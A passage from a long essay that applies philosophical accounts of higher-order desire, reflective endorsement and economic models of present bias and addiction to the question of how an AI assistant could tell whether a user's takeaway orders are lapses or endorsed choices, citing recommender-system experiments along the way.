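A second-order desire need not lead to action. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and would like to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients better. He does not want to take the drug, and he might sensibly put it out of reach before the craving starts. An assistant that ordered the drug because he said he wanted to want it would have misunderstood him.

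Frankfurt was more interested in what he called second-order volitions. A person has one when she wants a particular desire to move her to act, as Dana does if she wants to act on her desire to cook on Friday. He calls a creature with no second-order volitions a wanton. It acts on its strongest desire and doesn't care which desire that is. Animals and very young children are wantons, and adults can sometimes act like wantons.

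A wanton can think carefully about how to get what it wants. Dana could spend twenty minutes comparing menus and hunting for a voucher without asking whether she wants to be moved by her craving. So signs of deliberation in a behavioural record are poor evidence that the user endorses her choice.

### Three addicts

Frankfurt's best-known examples are three addicts with the same physical condition, all of whom always end up taking the drug.

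| | What he desires | Which desire he wants to act on |
|---|---|---|
| **Unwilling addict** | To take the drug, and also to refrain | The desire to refrain |
| **Wanton addict** | To take the drug, and perhaps also to refrain | He has no view |
| **Willing addict** | To take the drug | The desire to take it |

All three addicts could buy the same amount at the same times, so an assistant that saw only their purchases could not tell them apart. Yet Frankfurt thinks the unwilling addict takes the drug against his will, while the willing addict takes it freely, even though he could not have stopped. Blocking the purchase would give the unwilling addict what he wants but go against the wishes of the willing one.

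A fuller record might distinguish the unwilling addict from the willing one. The unwilling addict tries everything he can think of to resist his craving, so his record might include clinic appointments and deleted phone numbers. The willing addict would try to revive his craving if it faded, but it never does, so he doesn't need to. If the unwilling addict struggles only in his head, even the fuller records will match.

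In his later lectures, published as *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (2005), Frankfurt describes accepting one's own desires as the default condition, which people usually reach without noticing. Dana can therefore endorse buying milk without ever having thought about it. But he also says that people can accept a desire "in weary resignation", which makes acceptance harder to use as a signal. If the unwilling addict gets tired of fighting his craving after ten years and gives in, he seems to have become a willing one. Dana might likewise stop deleting the delivery app on Thursdays because she has given up, and her assistant could not distinguish this from contentment.

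### Why a higher desire should count for more

*Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) makes the most influential objection to Frankfurt's account, which is that a second-order volition is itself only a desire. If Dana wants curry, wants to cook, and wants to act on her desire to cook, she has three competing desires instead of two, and Frankfurt has not explained why the last is more her own than the others. She might care as little about it as a wanton cares about its cravings. Adding a third-order desire in its favour would raise the same problem, and so would adding a fourth-order one.

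Frankfurt anticipated this problem. He admits that people could keep forming desires about desires until they got tired, but he thinks they can end the series without being arbitrary. If someone wants, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work, he has committed himself. If a friend asks whether he also wants to have that second-order desire, he can reply that the question doesn't arise.

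Watson finds this appeal to commitment either lame or self-defeating. If the commitment is only a refusal to consider higher orders, it is arbitrary. If it is something more, the authority comes from the commitment and the hierarchy of desires is unnecessary, since Dana could simply commit herself to cooking. He seems right. Frankfurt also concedes that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously and without serious thought, which makes them an odd final authority on what she stands for.

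Frankfurt later relied more on wholeheartedness, the absence of conflict, at any level, between the desire that moves a person and the desires she wants to be moved by. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, lists it among several ideas Frankfurt introduced to stop the regress, and questions how far they succeed. Either way, it is of limited use to Dana's assistant, because there is no conflict to settle when Dana orders wholeheartedly, and the idea doesn't show which side is hers when she is torn.

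The ideal may also be a poor one. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* objects that the ideal treats ambivalence as a defect, even though people often learn and change through inner conflict. If Dana has mixed feelings about Friday takeaways, she may still be working out what she thinks, and an assistant that pressed her for a firm answer could cut this short.

People can also want to be different without disowning who they are now. Sayre-McCord and Smith (2014), in *Desires and Beliefs*, look for an account in which people can recognise that they aren't as they would like to be without treating their shortcomings as alien. This state of mind seems common. Dana may wish she loved cooking after work, know that she doesn't, and think that takeaway is the right dinner for the person she is. "I wish I wanted to cook" expresses a second-order desire, but it doesn't show that ordering takeaway was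 a lapse.

### Values and policies

Watson proposed comparing what a person desires with what she values. He defines her values as the principles and ends that she would describe, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as making up a good and defensible life. His examples include a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player places no value at all on doing this, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. More often, people value what they desire, but desire it more strongly than they value it.

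He also thinks that people usually begin by asking what is worth doing, not which of their desires they should act on. This helps an assistant, because Dana can readily say whether takeaway is a good idea on Friday, whereas hardly anyone has a view on which of their first-order desires should be effective. The two questions can also have different answers. She might dislike how much she craves curry but still think she was right to order it when her sister came round. Or she might be glad that she loves curry but think that ordering it last Friday was a mistake. Since the assistant has to arrange dinner, it should ask what she thinks of the order.

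Watson's account also helps with choices made while hungry. If Dana thinks, even when she is full on a Sunday, that a curry is well worth having on a Friday when she is hungry and tired, then her appetite is part of what makes the curry worthwhile, and her judgment is not suspect. But if she thinks so only while she is hungry, and rejects the idea before and afterwards, Watson would say that the desire has temporarily influenced her evaluation. The assistant can try to tell which is the case by asking her on Sunday to imagine being hungry and tired on a Friday, instead of asking what she feels like eating now.

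Michael Bratman, who invented the depressed drinker Sam, agrees with Watson's criticism of Frankfurt but doesn't think that valuing something is the same as judging it good. People value their own friends and children more than others they know are equally important. According to a review of his *Structures of Agency*, Bratman looks instead to "self-governing policies", which are general intentions about how much weight to give various considerations in decisions. Dana's policy might be that tiredness doesn't count against cooking, but a family crisis does. Bratman thinks such policies represent a person's own standpoint because they connect different times in her life, such as when Dana adopts a policy and when she later follows it.

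The reviewer isn't fully convinced, because it is unclear why a parent's policy of favouring her own child isn't irrational if she accepts that the welfare of two other children matters more. Policies would still be practical for an assistant, since a single policy covers many evenings. Once the assistant had learned Dana's policy, it could distinguish the night her sister visited from an ordinary Friday without asking her about each. As with a resolution, the assistant would still need to know whether the policy was really hers.

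### The second-largest slice of cake

People also have preferences about how they make decisions, and these can conflict with each other. Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants, calls them meta-preferences. His *Learning (meta-)preferences* gives an example that many people would endorse, which is that a choice between two options shouldn't depend on a third option that one doesn't take. He illustrates a violation with a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who chose apple pie over blueberry, then switched to blueberry when the waitress told him there was also cherry.

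A dinner guest might take the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy. If there are three slices, she takes the middle one. But if someone has already taken the largest, the middle slice is the biggest one left, so she takes the smallest. Her choice between those two slices changes because of a slice she was never going to eat, just as Morgenbesser's choice changed because of the cherry pie. Yet most people would defend her manners. Armstrong's explanation is that she has a meta-meta-preference, which in this case supports her choice over the general rule.

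An assistant given only the rule would try to correct her politeness. Armstrong tentatively suggests letting higher-level preferences override lower ones, and treating something as a bias only if the person endorses calling it one. He admits it might be better to weigh the levels against each other, but doesn't know how.

Her manners seem to win because the polite choice is sensible in this particular case, and probably not because they have support from a higher level. Someone who had considered only the abstract rule would probably have approved of it. A fuller description of the options may also remove the conflict. Taking the biggest slice on the plate is greedy, but taking the same slice when there is a bigger one beside it is not, so these are arguably different options.

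If Dana tells the assistant she wants to be consistent about Fridays, the assistant should show her some of the Fridays when she wasn't. She may decide she would change most of them but keep the one with her sister. Her answer about those evenings is better evidence of what she endorses than her approval of consistency in general.

### Calm, informed and unpressured

These ideas suggest a test: Dana endorses an order if she would approve of it after considering it while calm, informed and unpressured. The test doesn't require counting levels of desire, but someone has to decide what counts as calm, informed and unpressured, and those decisions can change the result.

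Dana should be calm because desires can colour her judgment, but a calm person can forget what the desire was like. Watson points out that someone who has never craved tobacco would find smoking after a good meal incomprehensible, and that people without an appetite for food could not fully understand why others value dining. If Dana considers Friday's curry after a large Sunday lunch, she may see only the cost and the calories. The test should keep hunger from influencing her judgment while still having her take into account that she will be hungry.

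The requirement that she be informed has no obvious limit. She could consider the price of the curry, its salt content, the courier's working conditions, or the fact that it is the only meal her son eats at the table. An assistant that mentioned the salt but not her son would be steering her, even if everything it said was true. Frankfurt remarks that vitamins were important to the ancient Greeks, who had never heard of them, because the Greeks cared about health. This suggests a useful restriction to facts that bear on what Dana already cares about. The assistant can tell her what she has spent on takeaways if she cares about saving, but it needn't lecture her about salt if she doesn't care about that.

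Removing pressure is straightforward when it comes from someone else, such as a partner who is listening, but much harder when it comes from Dana's upbringing. She can't set aside everything she has learned and then judge the order, because she would have no values left to judge it by. Watson says that people can step back from one set of principles only by relying on another.

If Dana sets the conditions herself, she may set them badly, for example by deciding that only her most disciplined moods count. If the company that makes the assistant sets them, its idea of a good evening will influence the result. Dana will also rarely be fully calm, informed and unpressured, so what she tells the assistant is only evidence of what she would say if she were.

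Two fair reflections can also disagree. Suppose Dana disapproves of Friday takeaways when she thinks about them on a quiet Sunday morning, but approves of them on an equally quiet Wednesday. The assistant should first check whether she knew or remembered something on one day but not the other. If she was thinking of her son on Wednesday but not on Sunday, the assistant can mention him and ask again.

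If that makes no difference, she may not have a settled view. Frankfurt thinks that someone with an unresolved conflict among her second-order desires may have no second-order volition. Watson also allows that there are things about which a person "simply does not know what to do or say". In that case, the assistant has no answer to discover, and asking her ten times and taking the majority would only invent one. She would neither clearly endorse nor clearly reject the takeaway.

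Approval in this test also doesn't rule out a lapse. Dana could break Friday's resolution out of tiredness and later judge that she was right to. Emily might judge the same about leaving her doctorate. If Dana disapproves on Sunday, she may simply have changed her mind since Friday.

### Articles people would ideally read

Most of the experimental evidence comes from online feeds, where researchers can compare what people click on with what they say they want. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) first showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles. People rated how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. They also said how likely they were to read it now and how likely they were to save it for later. The researchers used these two likelihoods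 for 42 of the articles to train models that predicted the actual and ideal ratings of the other ten.

They then recommended one of the ten articles to each of 6,488 new people. One group received the article that one model predicted they would actually most want to read, a second group received the article that another model predicted they would ideally most want to read, and the rest received a random article. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people in the first two groups for whom the two models picked different articles. The model of ideal preferences was more likely to pick personal finance tips, and the model of actual preferences was more likely to pick a paternity scandal.

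| | Fitted to actual preferences | Fitted to ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (1 to 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt the time was well spent (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt better off for having read it (1 to 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Would pay for the service each month | $1.84 | $2.19 |
| Would use the service again (1 to 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

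Everyone had to read the recommended article whether or not they had chosen it, so the later ratings don't come only from people who found it appealing beforehand. The results suggest that ideal preferences are more than what people say they want, because people also rated articles that matched those preferences more highly after reading them.

But the same self-image could explain both answers. Someone who likes to think of herself as responsible will say she would ideally read about personal finance, and she has the same motive to say afterwards that it was time well spent. Khambatta and colleagues asked these questions straight after a single article, and nobody had to pay for the service. Vanity would be less likely to influence the answers if people were asked a month later whether they had used any of the tips.

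The experiment also involved a fairly mild conflict between ideal and actual preferences. Among the people in the first study for whom the models disagreed, the article recommended for their ideals scored about 15 points higher out of 100 on how much they ideally wanted to read it, and only about 4 points lower on how much they actually wanted to. At seven on a Friday, Dana probably wants curry much more than lentils, so following her ideals would mean a larger sacrifice.

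The conflict was probably also more common than in an ordinary feed, because the researchers chose the ten articles partly for how far apart their actual and ideal ratings were. People were told that if they turned down the recommendation, they would get a random article from a set of ten. Sixty per cent of those offered their supposedly ideal article said they would rather have the random one, though they had to read the recommended one anyway. If an assistant suggested only what its users ideally wanted, they might usually decline.

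### Tweets people say they want

Social media companies have strong behavioural evidence for ranking posts by engagement, meaning how likely users are to click, reply or keep watching. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that several platforms gave some users a roughly chronological feed for long periods. These users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it, and the effects lasted for months or years. By revealed preference, people like the engagement-ranked feed better.

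In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users in February 2023, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Users rated the algorithm's tweets very slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Users' stated preferences therefore agreed weakly with the behavioural evidence in general and contradicted it on politics.

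The researchers then used these answers to build another timeline. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept each user's top ten out of about 20. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement timeline, and they made readers feel happier.

They also contained less hostility between political groups, but almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side; attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Users were apparently more bothered by insults aimed at their own side than by insults aimed at their opponents. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own side may be partly deliberate and not just an automatic bias, in which case asking people to reflect won't remove it.

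This part of the study was exploratory, and the researchers could only reorder about 20 tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. With more to choose from, users might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side. Where users had expressed no preference between tweets, the researchers also tried breaking the tie according to whether a tweet was hostile to the reader's opponents. This greatly reduced the hostility without showing people more from their own side, but the improvement came from the researchers' view of what a good feed contains.

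Neither experiment directly measured endorsement as the test defines it. Users in both studies answered dozens of questions in a row, and nobody checked whether they were calm or had relevant information. A quick "yes" to a tweet is a stated preference that might change after ten minutes' thought.

### Shame, wording and the true self

More thought would not always help, because a person can reflect carefully and still approve or disapprove of a desire for bad reasons. Watson imagines a man who believes that his sexual desires are the work of the devil. Unlike someone who chooses celibacy while accepting that he is giving up something of value, this man sees no value in sex at all. He would disapprove of his desires even when calm and alone. On Frankfurt's account, he would be acting against his will if he gave in to them, and an assistant that treated his second-order volitions as decisive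 would help him suppress them.

Watson can deal with some of these cases. Someone brought up to think that divorce is always wrong may feel guilty about leaving a marriage even though she sees no justification for staying. Watson says that her guilt doesn't express her values, because it persists independently of her judgment. But this helps only if she has already stopped believing what she was taught. If Dana would sincerely argue that good mothers cook on Fridays, this counts as her own view under the test, even if she holds it only because her family shamed her into it. Tracing the belief to her family wouldn't show that it isn't her own either, since she may have learned honesty from them in much the same way.

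The wording of a question can also produce an endorsement. Armstrong warns that an AI can influence which meta-preferences a person endorses through its choice of questions. "Would you like to be someone who cooks for her family on Fridays?" and "Would you like one night a week when you don't have to cook?" are both reasonable, and Dana could sincerely answer yes to both. If the assistant asked only one, it would record a clear endorsement of cooking or of takeaway. It should ask both, preferably in different weeks, and treat two yeses as a sign that she is torn. (An assistant that consults a user's reflection may influence it in other ways too.)

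Observers add their own biases when they decide which side of a conflict is the real person. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people were more likely to see someone's "true self" in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. For example, when told about a man who believed that homosexuality was wrong but desired other men, liberals were more likely to attribute the desire to his true self, and conservatives the belief.

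*Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (2014) reports five experiments in which people's belief in a good true self also affected what they thought someone valued and whether they thought he had shown weakness of will. This may help explain why May and Holton's participants saw more weakness in a man who gave in to a desire to pick fights than in one who went out for pizza. It is another reason not to let paid labellers judge which desires a user "really" endorses, since their answers may depend on what they themselves consider good. A nutritionist and a delivery company, for example, would probably disagree about whether Dana really wants the lentils or the curry.

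Dana may also be wrong about her own reasons, as users seem to have been in the study of AI writing help. Frankfurt notes that people can deceive themselves about second-order desires as much as about any others. Dana might sincerely say she approves of ordering on Fridays because work runs late, when she mainly wants to avoid an argument about the washing-up.

The assistant can check what she says against the behavioural record. If her reason is late work, the 18 orders should mostly fall on days when her calendar shows a late meeting. If they are just as common on days when she finished at four, the assistant can show her the dates and ask again. She may then give a different reason that she stands by, or decide that she doesn't approve of the orders after all.

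## Whether plans should outrank choices in the moment

Resolutions, regret, commitment devices and endorsement on reflection all rely on what Dana thinks when she isn't choosing dinner. She makes her resolution on Sunday, deletes the app on Thursday, regrets the curry on Saturday and considers it carefully only when she is calm. None of these signals includes what she wants when she orders at 7:04 on Friday. An assistant that uses them to identify lapses therefore assumes that a person's plans and reflections represent what she wants better than her choices in the moment do. Agreement among the signals can't support this assumption, because all four depend on it. If it is false, they will tend to be wrong in the same direction.

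### Choices as preferences

Some economists think that even addicts mostly do what they prefer. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, claim that addictions are usually rational, meaning that addicts look ahead and have stable preferences. In their model, a person's satisfaction depends on what she consumes now and on a stock left over from past consumption, which grows with each use and fades with time. With a harmful addictive good, a larger stock makes a given amount less satisfying but increases the benefit of an extra unit. A rational consumer foresees this and takes the future harm into account when deciding how much to consume.

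Suppose each of Dana's takeaways adds 1 to her stock, the stock halves by the following Friday, and, with all the consequences considered, she does best to order whenever it is above 0.7. One takeaway leaves a stock of 0.5 a week later, so she goes back to cooking. Two in a row leave 0.75, so she orders a third, which leaves 0.875, and she keeps ordering. Two stressful weeks could therefore start a lasting habit without her ever choosing against her own preferences.

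Some evidence suggests that addicts look ahead. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* reports that cigarette consumption falls after American states announce a tax rise but before it takes effect. However, smokers who are present-biased and know it would also look ahead, so this doesn't show that smokers' preferences are stable.

Dana's Sunday plans are a bigger problem for the theory. With stable preferences and a constant discount rate, she would carry out her plans unless she learned something new. If she sincerely planned to cook on 26 Sundays and then ordered on 18 Fridays, new information must have changed her mind 18 times. Becker and Murphy also admit that they use a weak concept of rationality. A person could discount the future very heavily, or even ignore it, and still count as rational. So even if the model fitted Dana's orders, that would not show that she endorses them.

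In *The Economics of Szasz*, Caplan (2006) proposes a test that doesn't depend on plans. Flu limits what a person can do, whereas heavy drinking, in his view, reflects an unusually strong preference for alcohol. To tell a limit from a preference, he asks whether incentives alone would change the behaviour. Pointing a gun at a paralysed man won't make him walk, but it would probably make an alcoholic put down the glass, which suggests that the alcoholic could have stopped all along. A later Econlib post (2019) addresses the objection that pressure can also cure some physical illnesses. Threatening a diabetic may lead him to lose weight and reverse the disease, but that takes time, while a drinker can respond at once.

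If £50 would get Dana to cook this Friday, Caplan would conclude that she could have cooked on the other Fridays and preferred not to. He would also distrust her regret, because expressing regret is a good way to avoid disapproval. That may explain what she tells her partner, but not why she deletes the app when nobody is watching. Caplan allows that a model of conflicting selves might fit a moderate drug user who says he wants to quit. Dana seems closer to that user than to the committed addict who only wants to be left alone.

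### Control without approval

Dana's response to £50 would show only that she can control what she does on one evening. She might still disapprove of what she does on the others. Sripada (2022), in *Mental Disorders Involve Limits on Control, Not Extreme Preferences*, explains how both can be true. Urges, habits and distractions lead to action unless the person stops them, which takes effort and sometimes fails. A person may be able to resist any single urge and still give in regularly if there are enough of them.

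Suppose Dana thinks of ordering 23 times on a Friday evening, and each time she has a 95% chance of dismissing the idea. Her chance of dismissing it all 23 times is 0.95²³, or about 31%, which is how often she cooks. The £50 might help her concentrate for one evening, but without it she would still order on most Fridays.

Sripada developed this account for conditions such as obsessive compulsive disorder, in which urges recur for months or years, and accepts that in everyday life people usually do what they most want. Dana's Fridays may not involve a struggle. If the delivery app's log records her often opening the app and closing it without ordering, that would be some evidence of a struggle.

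Sripada also points out that people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder attend clinics month after month to change behaviour that, on Caplan's view, they prefer. They might go only to satisfy other people, but then those people's disapproval should count as part of the option that provokes it. If Dana would rather cook than have takeaway and an argument about it, she will simply cook.

Sripada argues that it also doesn't help to say that such people prefer the behaviour but wish they had different preferences. If Dana's strongest preference is for takeaway, it is unclear why she works so hard to get rid of that preference. And if she wants even more to be rid of it, then takeaway isn't what she most prefers.

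An economist could answer that Dana's strongest preference changed between Thursday and Friday. That seems right, but it means her choices don't express one stable set of preferences, and it leaves open which day's preference should count. Sripada's account doesn't settle this either, because it describes goals as closely connected to a person's reflective judgments and so favours the reflecting self from the start.

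### The long-run criterion

Economists who accept that people are present-biased often still judge people's choices by the long-run criterion, which keeps ordinary discounting but drops β, the extra discount due to present bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin use this criterion, which in effect treats present bias as an error. By this standard, cooking is worth 1 to Dana and ordering is worth zero, so she should cook.

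The case for ranking plans above choices in the moment is that present bias favours whichever day is today. On every day before Friday, Dana would have wanted to cook on Friday evening, so her preference for takeaway that night looks like a brief exception.

But Dana doesn't have to cook on any of those earlier days. If people underrate effort or enjoyment they don't yet feel, the agreement between those days is weaker evidence than it seems. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes both sides of this dispute. Some people trust the advance choice because distance from the reward protects it from lapses of self-control. Others trust the choice in the moment because they think people appreciate a reward properly only when they are close to it.

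Suppose Dana has no present bias, but on Sunday she overlooks 1.8 units of enjoyment that she would get from a curry and a restful evening. She plans to cook because she thinks it is better by 1 unit. On Friday she takes that enjoyment into account, so cooking is worth 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 units relative to ordering, and she orders the curry. She makes the same plan and places the same order as the Dana with a β of 0.7. But if her assistant mistook her for that Dana and got her to cook, she would be 0.8 units worse off each week.

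Asking Dana at seven on Friday about *next* Friday, the test described earlier, also helps here because she can feel the appeal of the sofa when she answers. If she still chooses to cook next week, it is less likely that her plans fail only because she forgets how pleasant a takeaway is.

### Choices that agree

Bernheim and Rangel try to assess a person's welfare without deciding which self is right. Under their rule, one option is better for her than another only if she never chooses the other when both are available. They treat some features of a choice, such as its timing or which option is the default, as irrelevant to her welfare. If her choice between two options changes with one of these features, the rule doesn't rank them.

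With a β of 0.7, Dana plans to cook if the later benefit is above 5 but follows through only if it is above about 7.1. Under the rule, cooking is better for her when the benefit is above about 7.1, and takeaway is better when it is below 5. Between those values her choices conflict, so the rule doesn't determine which dinner is better for her. Her benefit is 6, which falls in that range. If her β were 0.95, the range would only run from 5 to about 5.3.

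The rule's result for Dana's record depends on which Fridays the assistant treats as the same choice. The table assumes that she made a new plan every Sunday.

| How the assistant compares her choices | Cooking is better | Takeaway is better | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| It treats all 26 Fridays as the same choice. | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| It compares each Sunday's plan with that Friday's dinner. | 8 | 0 | 18 |
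| It does the same, but Dana's plan was to order if work ran late, which it did on nine of the 18 takeaway nights. | 8 | 9 | 9 |

In the last row, the assistant treats dinner after a late meeting as a different choice from dinner after a short day. This distinction can be taken too far. If dinner chosen on Sunday and dinner chosen on the sofa also counted as different options, Dana's choices would never conflict, but the rule would give the assistant no guidance.

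Bernheim and Rangel suggest deciding whether a feature belongs in the description of the options by asking whether it would remain if someone else made the decision. If the assistant chose dinner, Dana would still be hungry and tired when she ate it, so her hunger and tiredness belong in the description. The time of her choice does not, because she would no longer be choosing at 7:04.

The rule settles even fewer choices about the distant future. Suppose someone has a β of 0.95 and makes a new decision every day. Ignoring ordinary discounting, a benefit 30 days away would have to be about 4.7 times as large as a pleasure today to rank higher under the rule, because anything smaller could lose out in some sequence of daily decisions. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their rule may help with short-term procrastination but not with retirement.

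### Choices made in error

Bernheim and Rangel would settle more cases by setting aside choices made by people who misunderstood their options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road. Stepping in front of a car coming from the right doesn't show that these visitors want to be hit.

The assistant can set aside either of Dana's choices if it was based on a mistake. She may have placed the order because she had forgotten the lasagne in the freezer, or made the plan because she underestimated how long cooking takes.

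Evidence of error could sometimes favour the planning self. Bernheim and Rangel argue from neuroscience that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward when the person encounters cues associated with the drug. They would therefore judge an addict's welfare by choices made away from those cues, such as advance commitments. But this argument doesn't extend to someone who is tired, knows what a curry costs and wants one. Without evidence that Dana misunderstood something, neither of her choices should be set aside.

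Asking Dana which choice should count would not settle the matter. Bernheim and Rangel point out that if she answers on Sunday, she is again choosing at a distance from the reward, so her answer can't show that such choices deserve more weight. If she answers at 7:04, she is already tempted. Asking which of those answers should count leads to a regress, much as adding further levels of desire did for Frankfurt. A penalty that Dana sets for herself is therefore further evidence of what she wants when she plans, but it can't show that her plans should prevail.

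Bernheim and Rangel find one way to favour early choices without first assuming that present bias is an error. They keep only decisions that settle everything at once, because these reflect a single point of view, and discard decisions made in stages. For someone spreading a budget over many periods, the best plan is then the one she would choose at the start. But the early self's choice prevails partly because later selves can't choose what happened before them, so nobody can observe what they would have preferred. The result also doesn't settle Dana's dinner, because she can choose between cooking and takeaway in one go on either Sunday or Friday.

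### Is there a consistent Dana underneath?

Many behavioural economists try to work out what a person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control, an approach known as preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach treats people as perfectly rational agents trapped inside faulty psychological shells. Psychologists have found the faults, but no one has shown that people would have consistent preferences without them.

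In one thought experiment, an ordinary man called Joe chooses whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner is Joe with perfect information, reasoning and self-control. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him. But these facts may not determine how he should weigh enjoyment against health. If they don't, he could still feel drawn to whatever is at the front, and choosing it would break no principle of reasoning. Self-control would help him stick to a judgment about which was better, but he hasn't reached one.

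Dana might be in the same position. Removing her mistakes would reveal what she wants only if her values settle how much a restful Friday matters compared with money and leftovers. If they don't, she could reason perfectly on both days and still favour cooking when she plans on Sunday and curry when Friday comes.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When two energy suppliers sell the same product, we can safely assume that customers would rather pay less. They contrast this with an experiment in which students who had been given a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. It is hard to see why owning the mug for a few minutes should double its value, but also hard to say which figure is wrong. Dana's dinner seems closer to the mug case, because it is hard to say which of her preferences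 is the mistake.

Their criticism also applies to models that divide the mind into an impulsive system and a reflective one, such as Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the video viewer. In psychological theories of this kind, the reflective system evolved later and often works by supporting the impulsive one. The reflective system may not have a complete set of preferences of its own, so treating its preferences as the viewer's real ones could mean relying on preferences that don't exist.

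### Replies to the criticism

The philosopher Daniel Hausman rejects Infante and colleagues' criticisms of his work and distinguishes his position from that of the behavioural economists. He defines a preference as a person's overall ranking of two options after considering everything she thinks relevant. She can reason badly about this, so her preference can be mistaken. Hausman treats preferences only as evidence of what would be good for a person, and doesn't think that satisfying them is what makes a life go well. Removing the effects of flaws such as inattention, short-sightedness and akrasia improves that evidence.

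This makes purification much more modest. A doctor can discount what a patient said while confused without believing that a perfectly rational patient is hidden inside them. Dana's assistant could likewise discount an order she placed after misreading the price. But Hausman accepts that sound reasoning may not rank every pair of options, so his approach can leave Dana's dinner undecided. Adding akrasia to the list of flaws helps only if the assistant already knows what she judged best on Friday.

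In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) offers another defence, which relies on structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) rather than procedural rationality (how she reasons). An economist can then ask what would make Dana's attitudes coherent without supposing that a better reasoner is trapped inside her. That seems to answer the complaint about hidden agents. But if her plan and her order conflict, she could restore coherence by changing either one, so coherence alone doesn't favour the plan.

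### Preferences made by choosing

Dana may not have had a settled preference before anyone asked. Kanwal and Tran review research suggesting that people often put together a preference when they need one, using whatever the situation brings to mind. People are more willing to accept a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even when the figures are equivalent. They may also rank options differently depending on whether they choose, rate or price them.

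Making a choice can change preferences too. People often come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially if their original preference was weak. If the assistant asks Dana on Sunday whether she wants to cook, her answer may partly create the preference it records. Ordering curry on Friday may then make her like takeaway more. If so, neither choice simply reflects what she wanted all along.

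Reflection can create preferences in the same way. Infante and colleagues describe how the decision theorist Leonard Savage preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with an 89% chance of $500,000, a 10% chance of $2,500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. These preferences contradicted his own theory of rational choice. He redescribed the gambles as draws from 100 lottery tickets, saw that 89 of the tickets made no difference to either choice, and reversed his second preference. He felt he had corrected an error. But reversing the first preference would also have made him consistent, and nothing shows that he already held the preference he ended up with before he reflected.

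Some of Dana's preferences may be more stable than others. Kanwal and Tran distinguish momentary wants from practical goals, commitments to being a certain kind of person, and broader values, which tend to last longer. Dana might have cared about her family and her savings for years without having a fixed view on Friday's dinner. Kanwal and Tran also want AI systems to influence preferences only in ways that people would endorse on reflection. That may be a sensible safeguard, but it gives people's reflective judgments authority over how their preferences should form, so it reintroduces the disputed assumption.

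An assistant can still act when there is no hidden preference to find. Infante and colleagues don't object to a doctor who reconciles an unconscious patient's inconsistent earlier answers to choose a treatment, provided the doctor doesn't claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted. If Dana's assistant always followed her plans, it could describe this as a rule for handling conflicts, not as knowledge of what she really wants.

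### What more data could settle

Some of these disagreements are about facts. On Sundays, the assistant could ask Dana how much she expects to enjoy a takeaway evening, and afterwards ask how much she did. If she keeps underestimating the pleasure, her plans rest on a mistake. The assistant could also ask on Fridays how unpleasant she expects cooking to be, and ask again after she has cooked. If cooking is usually less unpleasant than she expected, the mistake is in her Friday choices. Data could also show whether she fights off repeated urges and whether her plans respond to new information.

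Measuring enjoyment isn't a neutral way to decide, though. Infante and colleagues note that people judging how happy they are give too much weight to whatever they are thinking about. Asking about the curry may make the meal seem important, and asking about savings may do the same for the money. Varying the questions would reduce this problem, but someone would still have to decide how to combine the answers.

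Better data would also not settle disagreements about value. Suppose Dana knows on both days that cooking on Friday will take 5 units of effort and bring 6 units of benefit later. On Sunday she thinks the larger benefit should decide whether she cooks, and on Friday she thinks the effort counts for more because she has to make it now. She has no false belief on either day. Someone who calls her Friday choice an error is claiming that a person should care equally about the different times in her life, and a record of Dana's dinners could not prove that claim.

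People can also disagree about what an assistant is for. Infante and colleagues suggest that people who know their choices are inconsistent may still want those who act for them to respect those choices. This seems a natural view of an assistant, which works for Dana and isn't her guardian. But she chose both the plan she made on Sunday to cook and the takeaway she ordered on Friday, so respecting her choices doesn't settle whether the order replaces the plan or is what she made the plan to prevent.

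## How an assistant could combine the signals and act

Dana's assistant has to arrange Friday's dinner even if nobody is certain whether her plans or her choices in the moment should come first. If it provisionally puts her plans first, it can estimate how likely her takeaway orders are to be lapses, and compare the harm of mistaking a lapse for an endorsed choice with the harm of the reverse mistake.

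### Combining the signals

The assistant can combine the signals using Bayes' rule. It starts with odds that Dana's orders are lapses. For each signal, it multiplies those odds by how many times as common the signal is among people whose orders are lapses as among people who endorse their orders. The numbers in this example are assumed, not measured.

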